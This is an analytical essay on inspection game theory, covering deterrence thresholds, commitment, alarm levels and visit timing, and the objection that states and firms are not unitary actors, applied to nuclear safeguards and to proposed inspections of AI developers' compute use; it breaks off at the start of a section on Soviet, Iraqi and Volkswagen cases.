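# Limits of inspection game models when applied to states and AI developers

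## How an inspection game works and what it assumes

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who has too few visits to check everything and an inspected party that may gain by breaking a rule. The inspector chooses when or where to look, and the inspected party, which can be a state, a company or a single office, chooses whether to comply. Game theorists have used such models to study tax audits, fare dodging, pollution and smuggling, but the most developed application is nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, take the inspector's aim from a 1972 IAEA document: to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Because the aim is to prevent violations, even a detected violation counts as a failure.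 The inspected party also plans around the inspections, so a factory that samples its own output for defects is not playing an inspection game.

Several proposals for governing frontier AI would put inspectors in much the same position. An agreement might cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a model, for example, and inspectors would visit data centres to check. The scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) follows the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It combines on-site audits of major data centres with challenge inspections, which are surprise visits that a member state can request when it suspects a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists inspections to find undeclared clusters of AI chips. Visits would be scarce here too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026),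 physical inspection is deployable now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Somebody therefore has to work out how few visits are enough, as with reactors.

### The payoffs and the deterrence threshold

In the basic game, an inspected party that complies receives 0. If it commits a violation, it gains a prize, *d*, if it goes uncaught and suffers a penalty, *b*, if the inspector catches it. For a state, *d* might be the military value of a hidden weapons programme and *b* the sanctions that would follow exposure. For an AI developer, *d* might be the lead over rivals from a secret training run and *b* a fine or the loss of a licence. A violation discovered only after the inspected party has gained the prize counts as uncaught.

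The inspector pays *e* for each visit, loses *a* from a caught violation and loses a larger amount, *c*, from an uncaught one. These payoffs follow Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, except that Avenhaus leaves the cost of visits out of the arms control version. The table includes this cost because without it the inspector would never have a reason not to visit. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

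| | Inspected party complies | Inspected party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −*e*, 0 | −*a* − *e*, −*b* |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −*c*, *d* |

Arms control officials and political scientists have often complained that such a table treats a state that has ratified a treaty as a likely cheat. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show compliance to be the state's best choice without working out how the state would fare if it violated the treaty. That seems right. A positive *d* is an assumption used to test an inspection plan, not a claim that the state is likely to cheat.

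Let *P* be the detection probability, the chance that a violation comes to light in time to matter. A violator then expects −*bP* + *d*(1 − *P*). Violating pays no better than complying when this sum is zero or less, which rearranges to

*P* ≥ *d*/(*b* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. It depends only on the ratio of penalty to prize, *r* = *b*/*d*, and equals 1/(1 + *r*).

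If the prize is 1 and the penalty is 4, the threshold is 1/5, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation. If the prize rises to 100 and the penalty stays at 4, the threshold becomes 100/104, or about 96%, and the inspector has to find nearly every violation.

The examples so far assume that a visit always reveals a violation. Suppose instead that it does so only half the time. An inspector who visits with probability *p* then detects a violation with probability *p*/2, so the case with the small prize needs a visit rate of 40%. In the case with the large prize, no visit rate deters a violation. Even if the inspector always visits, a violator expects ½ × 100 − ½ × 4 = 48, against 0 for complying. Deterrence would require raising the penalty to 100 or making visits more likely to detect violations. Avenhaus gives the general condition that the chance of missing a violation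 must stay below 1/(1 + *d*/*b*).

Repeated visits can help if the violation stays in place and each visit has an independent chance of finding it. With a 50% chance per visit, five visits would bring the detection probability to 31/32, or 97%, just above the threshold. But if every visit misses for the same reason, for example because the chips are in a building that the inspectors do not know about, five visits are no better than one.

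How often a check misses a violation has to be measured, and there are some early estimates for AI. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a data centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models, and looked for the rhythm of a hidden training run. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method caught at least 96% of runs, with a 1% rate of false alarms (findings of violation against a party that complied). The most effective hiding strategy they tried concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of such runs. A detection probability of 87% deters any operator whose prize is less than about 6.7 times its penalty. With a penalty of 4, it deters operators with prizes up to about 27, but not one with a prize of 100. A single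 five-minute observation that catches 27% of runs deters only an operator whose prize is less than about 0.37 times its penalty.

### Why both sides randomise

Suppose now that the two sides choose at the same moment. If the inspector were certain to visit, the inspected party would comply. But if the inspected party were certain to comply, a visit would waste *e*, so the inspector would stay away. The inspected party would then violate, and the inspector would want to visit after all. No cell of the table is therefore stable, as long as a visit costs less than it saves (*e* < *c* − *a*). In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, both sides randomise. Each picks a probability that gives the other the same expected payoff from either option.

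The inspector visits at the rate *p* that makes violating worth exactly 0 to the inspected party. If visits never miss a violation, *p* = *d*/(*b* + *d*), which is the deterrence threshold again. The inspected party violates with the probability *q* that gives the inspector the same average payoff from visiting as from staying away. Visiting yields −*e* − *aq* on average and staying away yields −*cq*, so *q* = *e*/(*c* − *a*). If the inspector loses 1 from a visit, 10 from a caught violation and 30 from an uncaught one, *q* is 1/20, or 5%.

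The penalty *b* appears in the formula for the visit rate but not in the formula for the violation rate. With a prize of 1, raising *b* from 4 to 9 cuts the visit rate from 20% to 10%, while the inspected party still violates 5% of the time. The inspector's expected loss also stays at 1.5, because its savings from fewer visits are offset by losses from the additional violations it fails to catch.

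Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used this result to argue against the common view that stiffer penalties reduce crime. According to Tsebelis, that view mistakenly treats an opponent's behavior like the weather, which does not depend on what people do. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many drivers speed, because the police respond to them. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

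Tsebelis's result holds only if the inspector has no stake in the penalty. As Franckx explains in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (2002), the probability of a violation is whatever keeps the enforcer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so a penalty that the enforcer does not care about cannot affect it. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, the inspector keeps the fines, so the penalty does matter. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, and doubling the fine halves the dodging. In the model, the fines should also just cover the cost of the checks, but Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered about half. Avenhaus suspects that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors. An arms control inspectorate is not funded by sanctions, so Tsebelis's version fits it better on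 this point.

Franckx reports an objection by the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, who found that Tsebelis's result survives small changes in payoffs but that a large enough change can move the players to a different equilibrium. In the half-blind inspector example above, with a prize of 100 and a penalty of 4, the inspected party violates every time. If the penalty rises to 150, the threshold drops to 40%, which the inspector can reach by visiting 80% of the time, and with the same inspection costs as before the violation rate falls to 10%. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied to such criticism with two richer models, one with incomplete information and one with more than two strategies. In both, penalties again did not change the crime rate, a prediction that experimenters have since tested. Franckx's own analysis partly supports each side. When a party can break a rule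 to several degrees, the fines determine which degrees it mixes between, but not how often it picks each one.

### What commitment changes

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen raised a more damaging objection about timing. They argued that police forces announce a policy and stick to it, so a game in which both sides move at once is the wrong model. The same holds for an inspectorate that works under a treaty. Commitment here means that the inspector announces a randomised inspection plan in advance and cannot depart from it later. The technical literature calls this inspector leadership.

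Suppose a party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught. The inspector announces a visit rate of 21%, and a roulette wheel or another device that both sides can verify decides when the visits happen. Violating yields an expected 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 and complying yields 0, so the party always complies. A rate of 20%, which makes the party indifferent, can be enough. In the game that von Stengel analyses in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016), the inspector commits to the same rate it would use without commitment. The inspected party is indifferent at that rate but complies, because the inspector could otherwise secure compliance by raising the rate slightly.

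| Prize 1; visit costs 1; caught violation costs the inspector 10, uncaught 30 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit rate, with or without commitment | 20% | 10% |
| Violation rate without commitment | 5% | 5% |
| Inspector's expected loss without commitment | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Violation rate with commitment | 0% | 0% |
| Inspector's expected loss with commitment | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A higher penalty is worth having again, because it lets the inspector announce fewer visits and still get full compliance.

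All this assumes that the inspector cannot back out of its plan. Once the inspected party complies, each visit wastes money, and an inspector free to change its mind would stop visiting. The inspected party can work this out, so something has to hold the inspector to the plan. In nuclear safeguards, the funding arrangement may help. Avenhaus and Krieger describe governments agreeing on how often inspections take place and budgeting accordingly, so the IAEA does not weigh each visit against its cost. Patience may partly substitute for commitment. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studied a single long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted potential offenders, and found that a forward-looking inspector does as well as one who can commit. States and AI developers are few and not especially short-sighted, so it is unclear how far that finding applies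 to them.

Von Stengel shows that if the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the inspected party can count them, the inspector's commitment to a plan keeps the party compliant only while visits remain. After the last visit, the party violates whenever it still has something to gain. The inspector can avoid this by setting no quota and deciding at random in each period whether to visit.

The inspected party has no matching move because it has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to break its word, as Maschler (1966) pointed out in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. Maschler built on the first inspection game in the open literature, which Dresher (1962) presented in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation. Dresher gave the inspector a fixed number of checks to spread over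 a longer series of events, such as items from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. He also treated one side's gain as the other's loss, an assumption Maschler dropped because a caught violation is bad for both. Test ban problems dominated the field until about 1968, according to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) in *Inspection games in arms control*. Researchers then took up the statistics of measurement error because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from 1985 they worked on new problems from the treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

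### The four assumptions

The deterrence threshold rests on one inequality, −*bP* + *d*(1 − *P*) ≤ 0, and the inequality takes four things for granted.

1. There is one decision-maker on each side. The inspected party is a unitary actor, a state or company treated as one mind with one set of preferences. This enters as the inequality itself, which sets a gain against a loss as if the same person stood to receive both. Suppose that the official who would run a secret programme collects the whole prize of 1 but bears only a quarter of the penalty of 4. That official's threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, and an inspector who plans for 20% has deterred the state on paper and left the official undeterred.

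2. Both sides know the payoffs. An inspector who can commit needs only the penalty ratio *r*, but it does need that, because the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). When the sides move at once, the inspected party must also know *e*, *a* and *c*, which fix its violation rate. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications analysts can estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all, which is one reason why they also work with models that need none. An inspector who knows merely that *r* lies between 0.04 and 4 knows merely that the threshold lies between 20% and 96%.

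3. The penalty is credible: it really follows detection, and the inspected party expects it to. This enters through the term *bP*, in which every detection brings the full loss *b*. If a caught violator pays only half the time and otherwise keeps the prize, the probability that counts is *P*/2, and with a prize of 1 and a penalty of 4 the inspector needs a detection probability of 40%. If the penalty follows less than one detection in five, even certain detection does not deter.

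4. A violation is well defined, so that everyone can tell it from compliance. This enters as the 0 for complying, which presupposes that a party that keeps the rule never suffers for it. Avenhaus also treats the case with false alarms. If *A* is the probability of a false alarm over the same checks, and *f* is what one costs the inspected party, complying pays −*fA* and the threshold rises to (*d* + *fA*)/(*b* + *d*). With a prize of 1, a penalty of 4, and false alarms that strike a complying party a quarter of the time and cost it as much as a true finding, the threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. Suppose finally that the rule is so vague that a complying party is as likely to face a finding as a violator, and pays the same penalty. Then *A* equals *P*, *f* equals *b*, and the condition reduces to *P* ≥ 1 whatever the size of *b*. Raising the penalty does nothing, because it makes complying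 worse by exactly as much as it makes violating worse.

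## The case for the model as a design tool

Some of an inspector's questions depend much less than others on the four assumptions. An inspectorate with three visits a year has to decide when to make them, and how large a gap in the records should count as an alarm, whatever it believes about the motives of the party it inspects. Avenhaus and Krieger separate these decisions from the question of deterrence. In their models of an inspector who wants to find a violation as early as possible, they assume that the inspected party will commit one and will choose the time when it is hardest to detect. The best inspection plan then depends only on technical parameters, such as the number of visits and the chance that a visit misses a violation. The inspected party's gains and losses, which they call political parameters, matter when the inspector wants to know whether the party will comply, or when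 false alarms cause losses.

Planning against the worst opponent is useful even if the actual opponent is not rational. If a plan finds the best-hidden violation 60% of the time, it finds any clumsier violation of the same kind at least as often. This guarantee holds whether a head of state or a single department ordered the violation, and whether or not anyone weighed the penalty.

### Setting an alarm level

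*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the general inspection problem as a statistical hypothesis test extended to cases where the inspected party may be shaping the data.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, worked out what an inspector should do about this. The inspector announces a test procedure, a rule for which measurements will raise an alarm at each of *n* stages. The inspected party then chooses either to comply or to divert a fixed amount of material, divided among the stages however it likes. Neither side can change its plan afterwards. As before, *A* is the probability of a false alarm over the whole period. Let *M* = 1 − *P* be the probability of missing a violation over the same period.

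The inspector sets the false-alarm rate *A* at, say, 5% and compares all the procedures with that rate. For each one, it finds the division of the material that is least likely to raise an alarm. It then chooses the procedure with the highest chance of an alarm in this worst case. The choice doesn't depend on payoffs, because a violator wants to escape detection whatever the size of the prize and the penalty.

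Suppose an inspector measures a plant's material once a quarter, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 kg. The operator wants to remove 4 kg over the year. The inspector could test each quarter separately and raise an alarm if more than 2.23 kg seems to be missing, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5% for the year. The chance of detection is then 96% if the operator takes all 4 kg at once, but only 37% if it takes 1 kg each quarter. Alternatively, the inspector could add up the four measurements at the end of the year and raise an alarm if the total shortfall exceeds 3.29 kg. The false-alarm rate is still 5%, and the chance of detection is 64% however the operator divides the 4 kg. No procedure with a 5% false-alarm rate can guarantee a higher chance of detection. So the inspector should add up the year's measurements, and it can know this without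 estimating what 4 kg is worth to the operator or how much sanctions would hurt it.

The payoffs enter afterwards, in one equation that fixes the false-alarm rate:

−*b* + (*b* + *d*)*M*(*A*) + *fA* = 0

Here *M*(*A*) is the miss probability that the best procedure guarantees at a false-alarm rate of *A*, and *f* is again the inspected party's loss from a false alarm. The equation is the deterrence threshold with false alarms, rewritten in terms of misses. Its first two terms are the expected payoff from violating. They combine the penalty with the chance of a miss, which would let the violator avoid the penalty and gain the prize. The expected payoff from complying is −*fA*, so the sum is zero exactly when violating and complying are equally good for the inspected party. An inspector who tolerates more false alarms misses fewer violations, and under very general conditions only one value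 of *A* solves the equation.

With a prize of 1, a penalty of 4 and a false-alarm cost of 1, the solution for the plant is a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and a detection probability of 20%. With a prize of 100, the false-alarm rate rises to 43% and the detection probability to 97%. The inspector adds up the four quarters in both cases, but with the larger prize it lowers the alarm level from a shortfall of 5.7 kg to about 0.4 kg. An alarm that goes off at 43% of honest plants is hardly usable, so an inspector facing the larger prize needs better instruments more than a different alarm level.

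Only the ratios *b*/*f* and *d*/*f* matter in this equation, but Avenhaus and Okada add that often nobody can estimate even a range for the payoffs. An inspectorate in that position could still ask its member governments what rate of false alarms they will tolerate, and choose the best procedure for that rate.

The derivation assumes constant payoffs: the prize, the penalty and the loss from a false alarm are the same whenever the alarm comes and however the operator divides the material. Early detection then has no extra value, so the inspector loses nothing by waiting until the last stage, when it has the most data. This assumption suits an annual check on nuclear material better than a secret training run that might finish early in the year. Avenhaus and Okada also analysed a model with an endless series of stages and payoffs that change over time. Here the inspector fixes the average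 time until a false alarm and minimises the average time it takes to detect the best-hidden violation. If a violation shifts every measurement by two standard deviations, an inspector whose alarm level gives one false alarm per 100 periods detects it after 2.7 periods on average. Payoffs again enter only through one further equation.

In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) applied a similar approach to two real types of nuclear facility, a storage site and a fuel fabrication plant. They calculated how long a violation would go undetected with a given number of visits, or how many visits would meet a given target. There are far fewer recorded applications outside nuclear safeguards. In their 2020 monograph, Avenhaus and Krieger regret that analysts of other arms control treaties have made little use of inspection games that play out over time. They also found no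 published real-world applications of the many models in which customs officers try to catch smugglers crossing a strait.

### Placing three visits in a year

An inspector has to decide when to collect evidence as well as how to judge it. Von Stengel solved this timing problem for *m* visits over *n* periods. The inspected party plans up to *k* violations, at most one per period, and each may bring a different prize. In a series of thefts of nuclear material, for example, the theft that provides the last of the material needed for a bomb would bring the largest prize. The party sees each visit when it happens, so it knows how many are left. If a violation is caught, the penalty is *r* times the prize it would have brought.

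In each period, the inspector should visit with probability

*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*), where *s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *r*ᵐ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *m*.

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* periods out of *n*, where *n* is the number of periods left and *m* is the number of visits left.

With 12 months, 3 visits and *r* = 1, *s*(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and *s*(11, 2) = 1 + 11 + 55 = 67, so the inspector visits in January with probability 67/299, or about 22%. The chance of a February visit falls to 16% after a January visit and rises to 24% otherwise. If *r* is 0, only the last term of each sum remains, so the chance of a January visit is 55/220, or 25%, and every set of three months is equally likely.

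| Penalty ratio *r* | Chance of a visit in January | Chance of a visit in December | Party's expected payoff (one planned violation, prize 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 22% | 45% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 16% | 78% | 0.22 |

A higher penalty ratio pushes visits towards the end of the year. A party with a lot to lose would rather wait until the inspector has used all three visits and then violate without risk, so the inspector has to keep a visit in reserve. The last column is also the probability that waiting succeeds, because it succeeds whenever the third visit comes before December. Complying all year would give the party a payoff of 0, so none of these timetables deters it for the whole year. The formula makes the best use of a given number of visits, but that number may still be too small to deter a violation.

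The number of planned violations, *k*, does not appear in the formula. This is useful because an inspector who stays away in January does not learn whether anything happened then. In other games of this type, the best visit rate depends on how many violations the party still plans, which an inspector can hardly know. Dresher had solved the two extreme cases, a party that wants to violate once and a party that wants to violate as often as possible, but he did not calculate the visit rates. Von Stengel remarks that Dresher would most likely have noticed that the rates are the same if he had calculated them. The case of a single violation is easy to understand, because the inspector's choices no longer matter once the party has got away with it. The inspector can therefore always act as if the violation is still to come. Von Stengel has no better explanation for the general result than the proof.

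Von Stengel also proved that the visit rate is independent of *k* only if the penalty is proportional to the prize, with the same *r* for every violation. This is a strong condition. Suppose that an AI developer loses its licence for any breach, a penalty of 4, and that its first secret training run is worth 1 to it, while a second run that builds on the first is worth 100. The penalty ratio then falls from 4 to 0.04 between the two runs, and the inspector would have to know whether the first had already happened. The theorem also requires that a visit always reveals a violation in the same period, and that play ends once the inspector catches the party. Von Stengel defends the second requirement by arguing that a known violator would come under much tighter surveillance. He leaves missed violations, false alarms and several inspected parties to future work.

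If the prize is so large that *r* is close to 0, the best plan is an even lottery over the months, which an inspectorate can run without knowing any payoffs. A violation in a month fixed in advance then has a 25% chance of coinciding with a visit. But the deterrence threshold is now close to 100%, so the lottery will not deter anyone who wants the prize. It can still find violations, which is useful if other parties can respond to the discovery.

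However, the lottery is not always the safer choice. If *r* is really 1, a party that waits for the third visit before violating will succeed 75% of the time under the lottery and 55% of the time under the timetable designed for that ratio.

### Preferences the inspector does not know

Modellers usually represent an inspector who does not know *r* by listing several possible types of inspected party, each with its own payoffs, and giving each type a probability. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir (1991) studied inspector leadership under such incomplete information. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, worked through a version with three types. A violator always breaks the treaty, a complier never does, and a deterrable party does unless the chance of detection is high enough. The inspector measures nuclear tests with seismic instruments and must choose the reading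 above which it will accuse the other side of exceeding the agreed limit. A lower cut-off catches more violations but leads to more false accusations.

If the other side is likely enough to be deterrable, the inspector should choose the cut-off that just deters it, as in the ordinary game. Otherwise it should give up on deterrence and choose the cut-off from the prior odds of a violation, as a statistician would. Verification may not be worth having if the other side is almost certainly a complier. Weissenberger shows that, when the inspector can rule out the violator type, verifying at the deterring cut-off is better than not verifying if the probability of a deterrable party exceeds the expected harm from false accusations. For example, if the cut-off leads to a false accusation against 10% of compliant parties, and a false accusation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected violation,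 verification is worthwhile if the probability of a deterrable party is above 5%.

Weissenberger also gives a reason to set the visit rate above the minimum needed for deterrence. In the commitment example with a prize of 1 and a penalty of 4, the inspector's expected loss is 0.2 at an announced visit rate of 20%, but 26.4 at 19%, because the party then violates. The inspector should make more visits than the minimum, because a rate of 25% raises the loss only to 0.25 and would still deter the party if its prize were a third larger than the inspector thought.

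A small margin doesn't help when the estimates of the prize differ by a factor of a hundred. Suppose the same inspector sees an 80% chance that the prize is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 100. Visiting 20% of the time deters only a party with the small prize and costs 5.4 on average, mostly from undetected violations by a party with the large prize. Visiting about 96% of the time deters both and costs 0.96, so the inspector should visit almost always. If each visit costs 10 instead of 1, the two averages become 7.2 and 9.6, and the inspector does better to deter only a party with the small prize. In both cases, the inspector has replaced an unknown payoff with a probability for each type, and it still needs a source for those probabilities.

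### Imperfect checks and several inspected parties

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, studied how countries behave when verification is imperfect and no third party enforces the agreement. One paradox he derived is that countries use a better verification technology less often. This can happen in the basic game, where an inspector whose visits miss half of all violations has to visit twice as often as one whose visits miss none. If the inspector cannot commit to a plan, the better technology also lowers the violation rate, from 10% to 5% with the costs used above. The number of visits is therefore a poor measure of how well an inspectorate is doing. Clear findings may be a poor measure too, because a more ambiguous system can deter violations better, according to *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*.

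Imperfect checks also affect how an inspectorate should divide its staff among several parties. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) found that an inspectorate monitoring two parties should send everyone to one of them, chosen at random, if each additional inspector adds more to the chance of detection than the one before. If each adds less, it should divide them between the two.

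Suppose one team has to cover two data centres whose operators both have a penalty ratio of 1, so the threshold for deterrence is 50%. If a full team always finds a violation but half a team finds it only 25% of the time, the inspectorate should toss a coin and send the whole team to one site. Each operator then faces a 50% chance of detection, which is just enough to deter it, while splitting the team would deter neither. But if half a team finds a violation 70% of the time, for example because a modest sample of the records usually reveals it, splitting the team is better. A requirement that every member receive the same share of inspection effort would rule out the coin toss. Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that such constraints, when fixed in advance, can waste a significant part of the effort.

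In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011), Avenhaus and Canty extended the analysis to many states, mainly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and looked for the conditions under which inspections deter violations. They preferred a formal, quantified method because the treaty's original conception stressed objectivity. Such a method helps in practice because an inspectorate that visits one member more often than another has to justify the difference. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) gives a method for assigning inspectors to individual facilities in several countries.

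These calculations still depend on political judgement. *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (Canty and Avenhaus, 1996) derives the probabilities with which inspectors should visit different locations in a state when looking for undeclared activities. These probabilities depend on a subjective assessment of each location's importance. An AI inspectorate that used this method would have to judge how much each cluster of chips could contribute to a secret training run, and so would still be estimating the prize.

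## The objection that states and companies do not decide as one

The methods described so far treat each inspected party as a single decision-maker. Lawyers and organisation theorists object that breaches seldom begin with one person weighing the gain against the penalty. Many come from vague rules or weak administrations, and others from employees whose interests differ from their employer's. Inspecting often enough to deter a single decision-maker may do little to prevent such breaches.

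### Breaches that nobody calculated

Chayes and Chayes gave the best-known version of the objection in *On Compliance* (1993). They argue that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties. They ask, for example, how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The claims that states generally comply and that they comply only when it serves their interests are therefore both assumptions, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Chayes and Chayes allow that a single rational actor may be a useful assumption in game theory, but for the practical work of improving compliance, they prefer to assume that states tend to keep their word.

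One reason Chayes and Chayes give for expecting states to comply with treaties is that decisions take time and effort. Once a government has ratified a treaty, its officials follow it routinely instead of reconsidering each month whether to obey, and a colleague who argues for an open breach has to win over everyone else. States also negotiate treaties for years and can refuse to sign, so a treaty usually suits its members fairly well. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which the country seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. The survey is weak evidence about secret violations, which a survey of known disputes tends to miss.

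If states rarely decide to cheat, the many apparent breaches need another explanation. Chayes and Chayes point first to ambiguous treaty language. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union placed some radars as far as 400 km from the border, which was arguably still the periphery. It then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. It eventually admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty.

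The United States had its own grey areas. Under President Reagan, a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each proposed test of a space-based missile defence against intricate internal rules. The lawyers applied them conscientiously and concluded that the tests complied. But the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests. An inspector visiting the programme would have met people who sincerely believed they were keeping the treaty.

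Other breaches come from a lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries that lacked the necessary expertise, which a larger penalty would not have given them. Capacity matters even more when a treaty obliges a state to control private firms. UN and IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its secret nuclear weapons programme, although the governments of those two countries were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports. An AI treaty would create the same difficulty if it held governments responsible for what private developers do in their data centres.

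Finally, compliance can take time. The 1991 START agreement gave the superpowers seven years to cut their nuclear arsenals, so an inspection in the second year would have found far more weapons than the final limits allowed.

In the inspection game's notation, these breaches have no prize *d*. A party that does not know it is breaking a rule, or cannot stop, will not respond to a higher detection probability or a larger penalty. Inspections can still help by showing what is wrong, but Chayes and Chayes favour procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial assistance, and pressure on governments to explain themselves in public. They reserve coercion for egregious cases. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later replied that high compliance may mean only that treaties require little, an argument that is part of the dispute over penalties.

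One example in *On Compliance* fits the inspection game better than it fits the paper's own argument. From 1954, a series of agreements limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Compliance was poor because nobody could measure what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which shipping authorities could easily check, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Captains who dumped oil were presumably doing so to save time and money, and they stopped when detection became almost certain. But the improvement came from rewriting the rule, a change nobody would have found by calculating visit rates under the old one.

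### Routines and managers' errors

The claim that bureaucracies follow rules by habit comes from organisation theory. Herbert Simon argued that people in organisations "satisfice", meaning they choose a familiar option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Graham Allison applied this idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis in *Essence of Decision* (1971). He compared the usual account, in which a government chooses the best means to its ends, with two others. In one, a government is a collection of organisations carrying out standard procedures. In the other, officials bargain with each other and may produce a result that none of them wanted.

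Soviet crews laid out the missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home and barely camouflaged them, which helped American analysts recognise them in aerial photographs. This is puzzling if a single planner in Moscow was directing the whole deception, but less so if the construction teams built what they always built. This is partly good news for inspectors, because an organisation that follows its usual routines while violating a rule leaves familiar traces.

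Internal politics can also mislead an analyst about what a state wants. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) examined talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union nearly agreed on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955 and then failed to conclude it. Declassified documents indicated that the United States had not wanted an agreement at the time. Evangelista therefore criticised theories of cooperation that treat each government as a single actor, because they leave out the domestic pressure to arm. An inspectorate's estimate of a state's prize and penalty may likewise hold only while the same coalition stays in power.

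Companies make errors for reasons similar to those Simon described. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, describes managers who deal with the most pressing problems while other risks grow beyond what they would accept if they noticed them. The evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. Plants became safer after OSHA penalised them, but the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz's explanation is that the inspection drew managers' attention to hazards they already had good reason to remove, because accidents are expensive.

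OSHA's ordinary fines were tiny, so this finding is weak evidence about the effect of a penalty as large as losing a licence. Scholz still wants large penalties for firms that refuse to cooperate. But the error account changes where inspectors should go. Scholz suggests sending them to the most error-prone firms, which in workplace safety are generally medium-sized. In an inspection game, they would go where the gain from breaking the rules is largest compared with the penalty, and these may be different firms.

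### The insider's threshold

Some people inside an organisation calculate perfectly well, but for themselves. Suppose that an insider can commit a violation alone and gains *g* if nobody catches it. The organisation's penalty is *b*, and the insider bears a share *s* of it. With the insider's payoffs in place of the organisation's, the deterrence threshold becomes

*g*/(*g* + *sb*).

With *g* = 1 and *b* = 100, it rises quickly as the insider's share of the penalty falls.

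| Insider's share of the penalty, *s* | Insider's loss if caught, *sb* | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 91% |

An inspectorate that treats the organisation as one person would aim for a detection probability slightly above 1%. At that probability, an insider who bears a hundredth of the penalty would still have an expected gain of about 0.98 from a violation. To lower the detection probability needed to deter this insider to 1%, a government would have to raise the organisation's penalty from 100 to about 10,000, or impose a loss of about 99 on the insider personally.

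An insider's share of the gain matters as much as their share of the penalty. An employee who receives 1% of what the organisation gains and bears 1% of what it loses has the same threshold as the organisation. A bonus for meeting a deadline changes the employee's threshold if the company pays it before anyone discovers the violation and never reclaims it.

How much a reckless insider matters depends on who else has to agree to the violation. Suppose an engineer's threshold for being deterred is a 50% chance of detection and the chief executive's is 1%. If the engineer can act alone, the inspectorate needs a detection probability of 50%. If both must consent, 1% is enough, because the chief executive will refuse. So the inspectorate has to plan for the highest threshold among people who can act alone, but only for the lowest among people who must all agree.

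An organisation with a lot to lose also has a reason to police its own staff. If internal auditors independently catch 40% of violations and punish the engineer as severely as an outside finding would, external inspectors need to catch only 17% to bring the combined probability of detection to 50%. This helps only if the company acts on what its auditors find, and a company that benefits from the violation might prefer to keep quiet.

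### The Soviet, Iraqi and Volkswagen cases

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. The decision came from the top of the party and the government. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the leadership created in the early 1970s. A small circle of political, military and intelligence officials knew about the whole programme, tens of thousands of employees knew about parts of it, and many of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record knew little or nothing about it.

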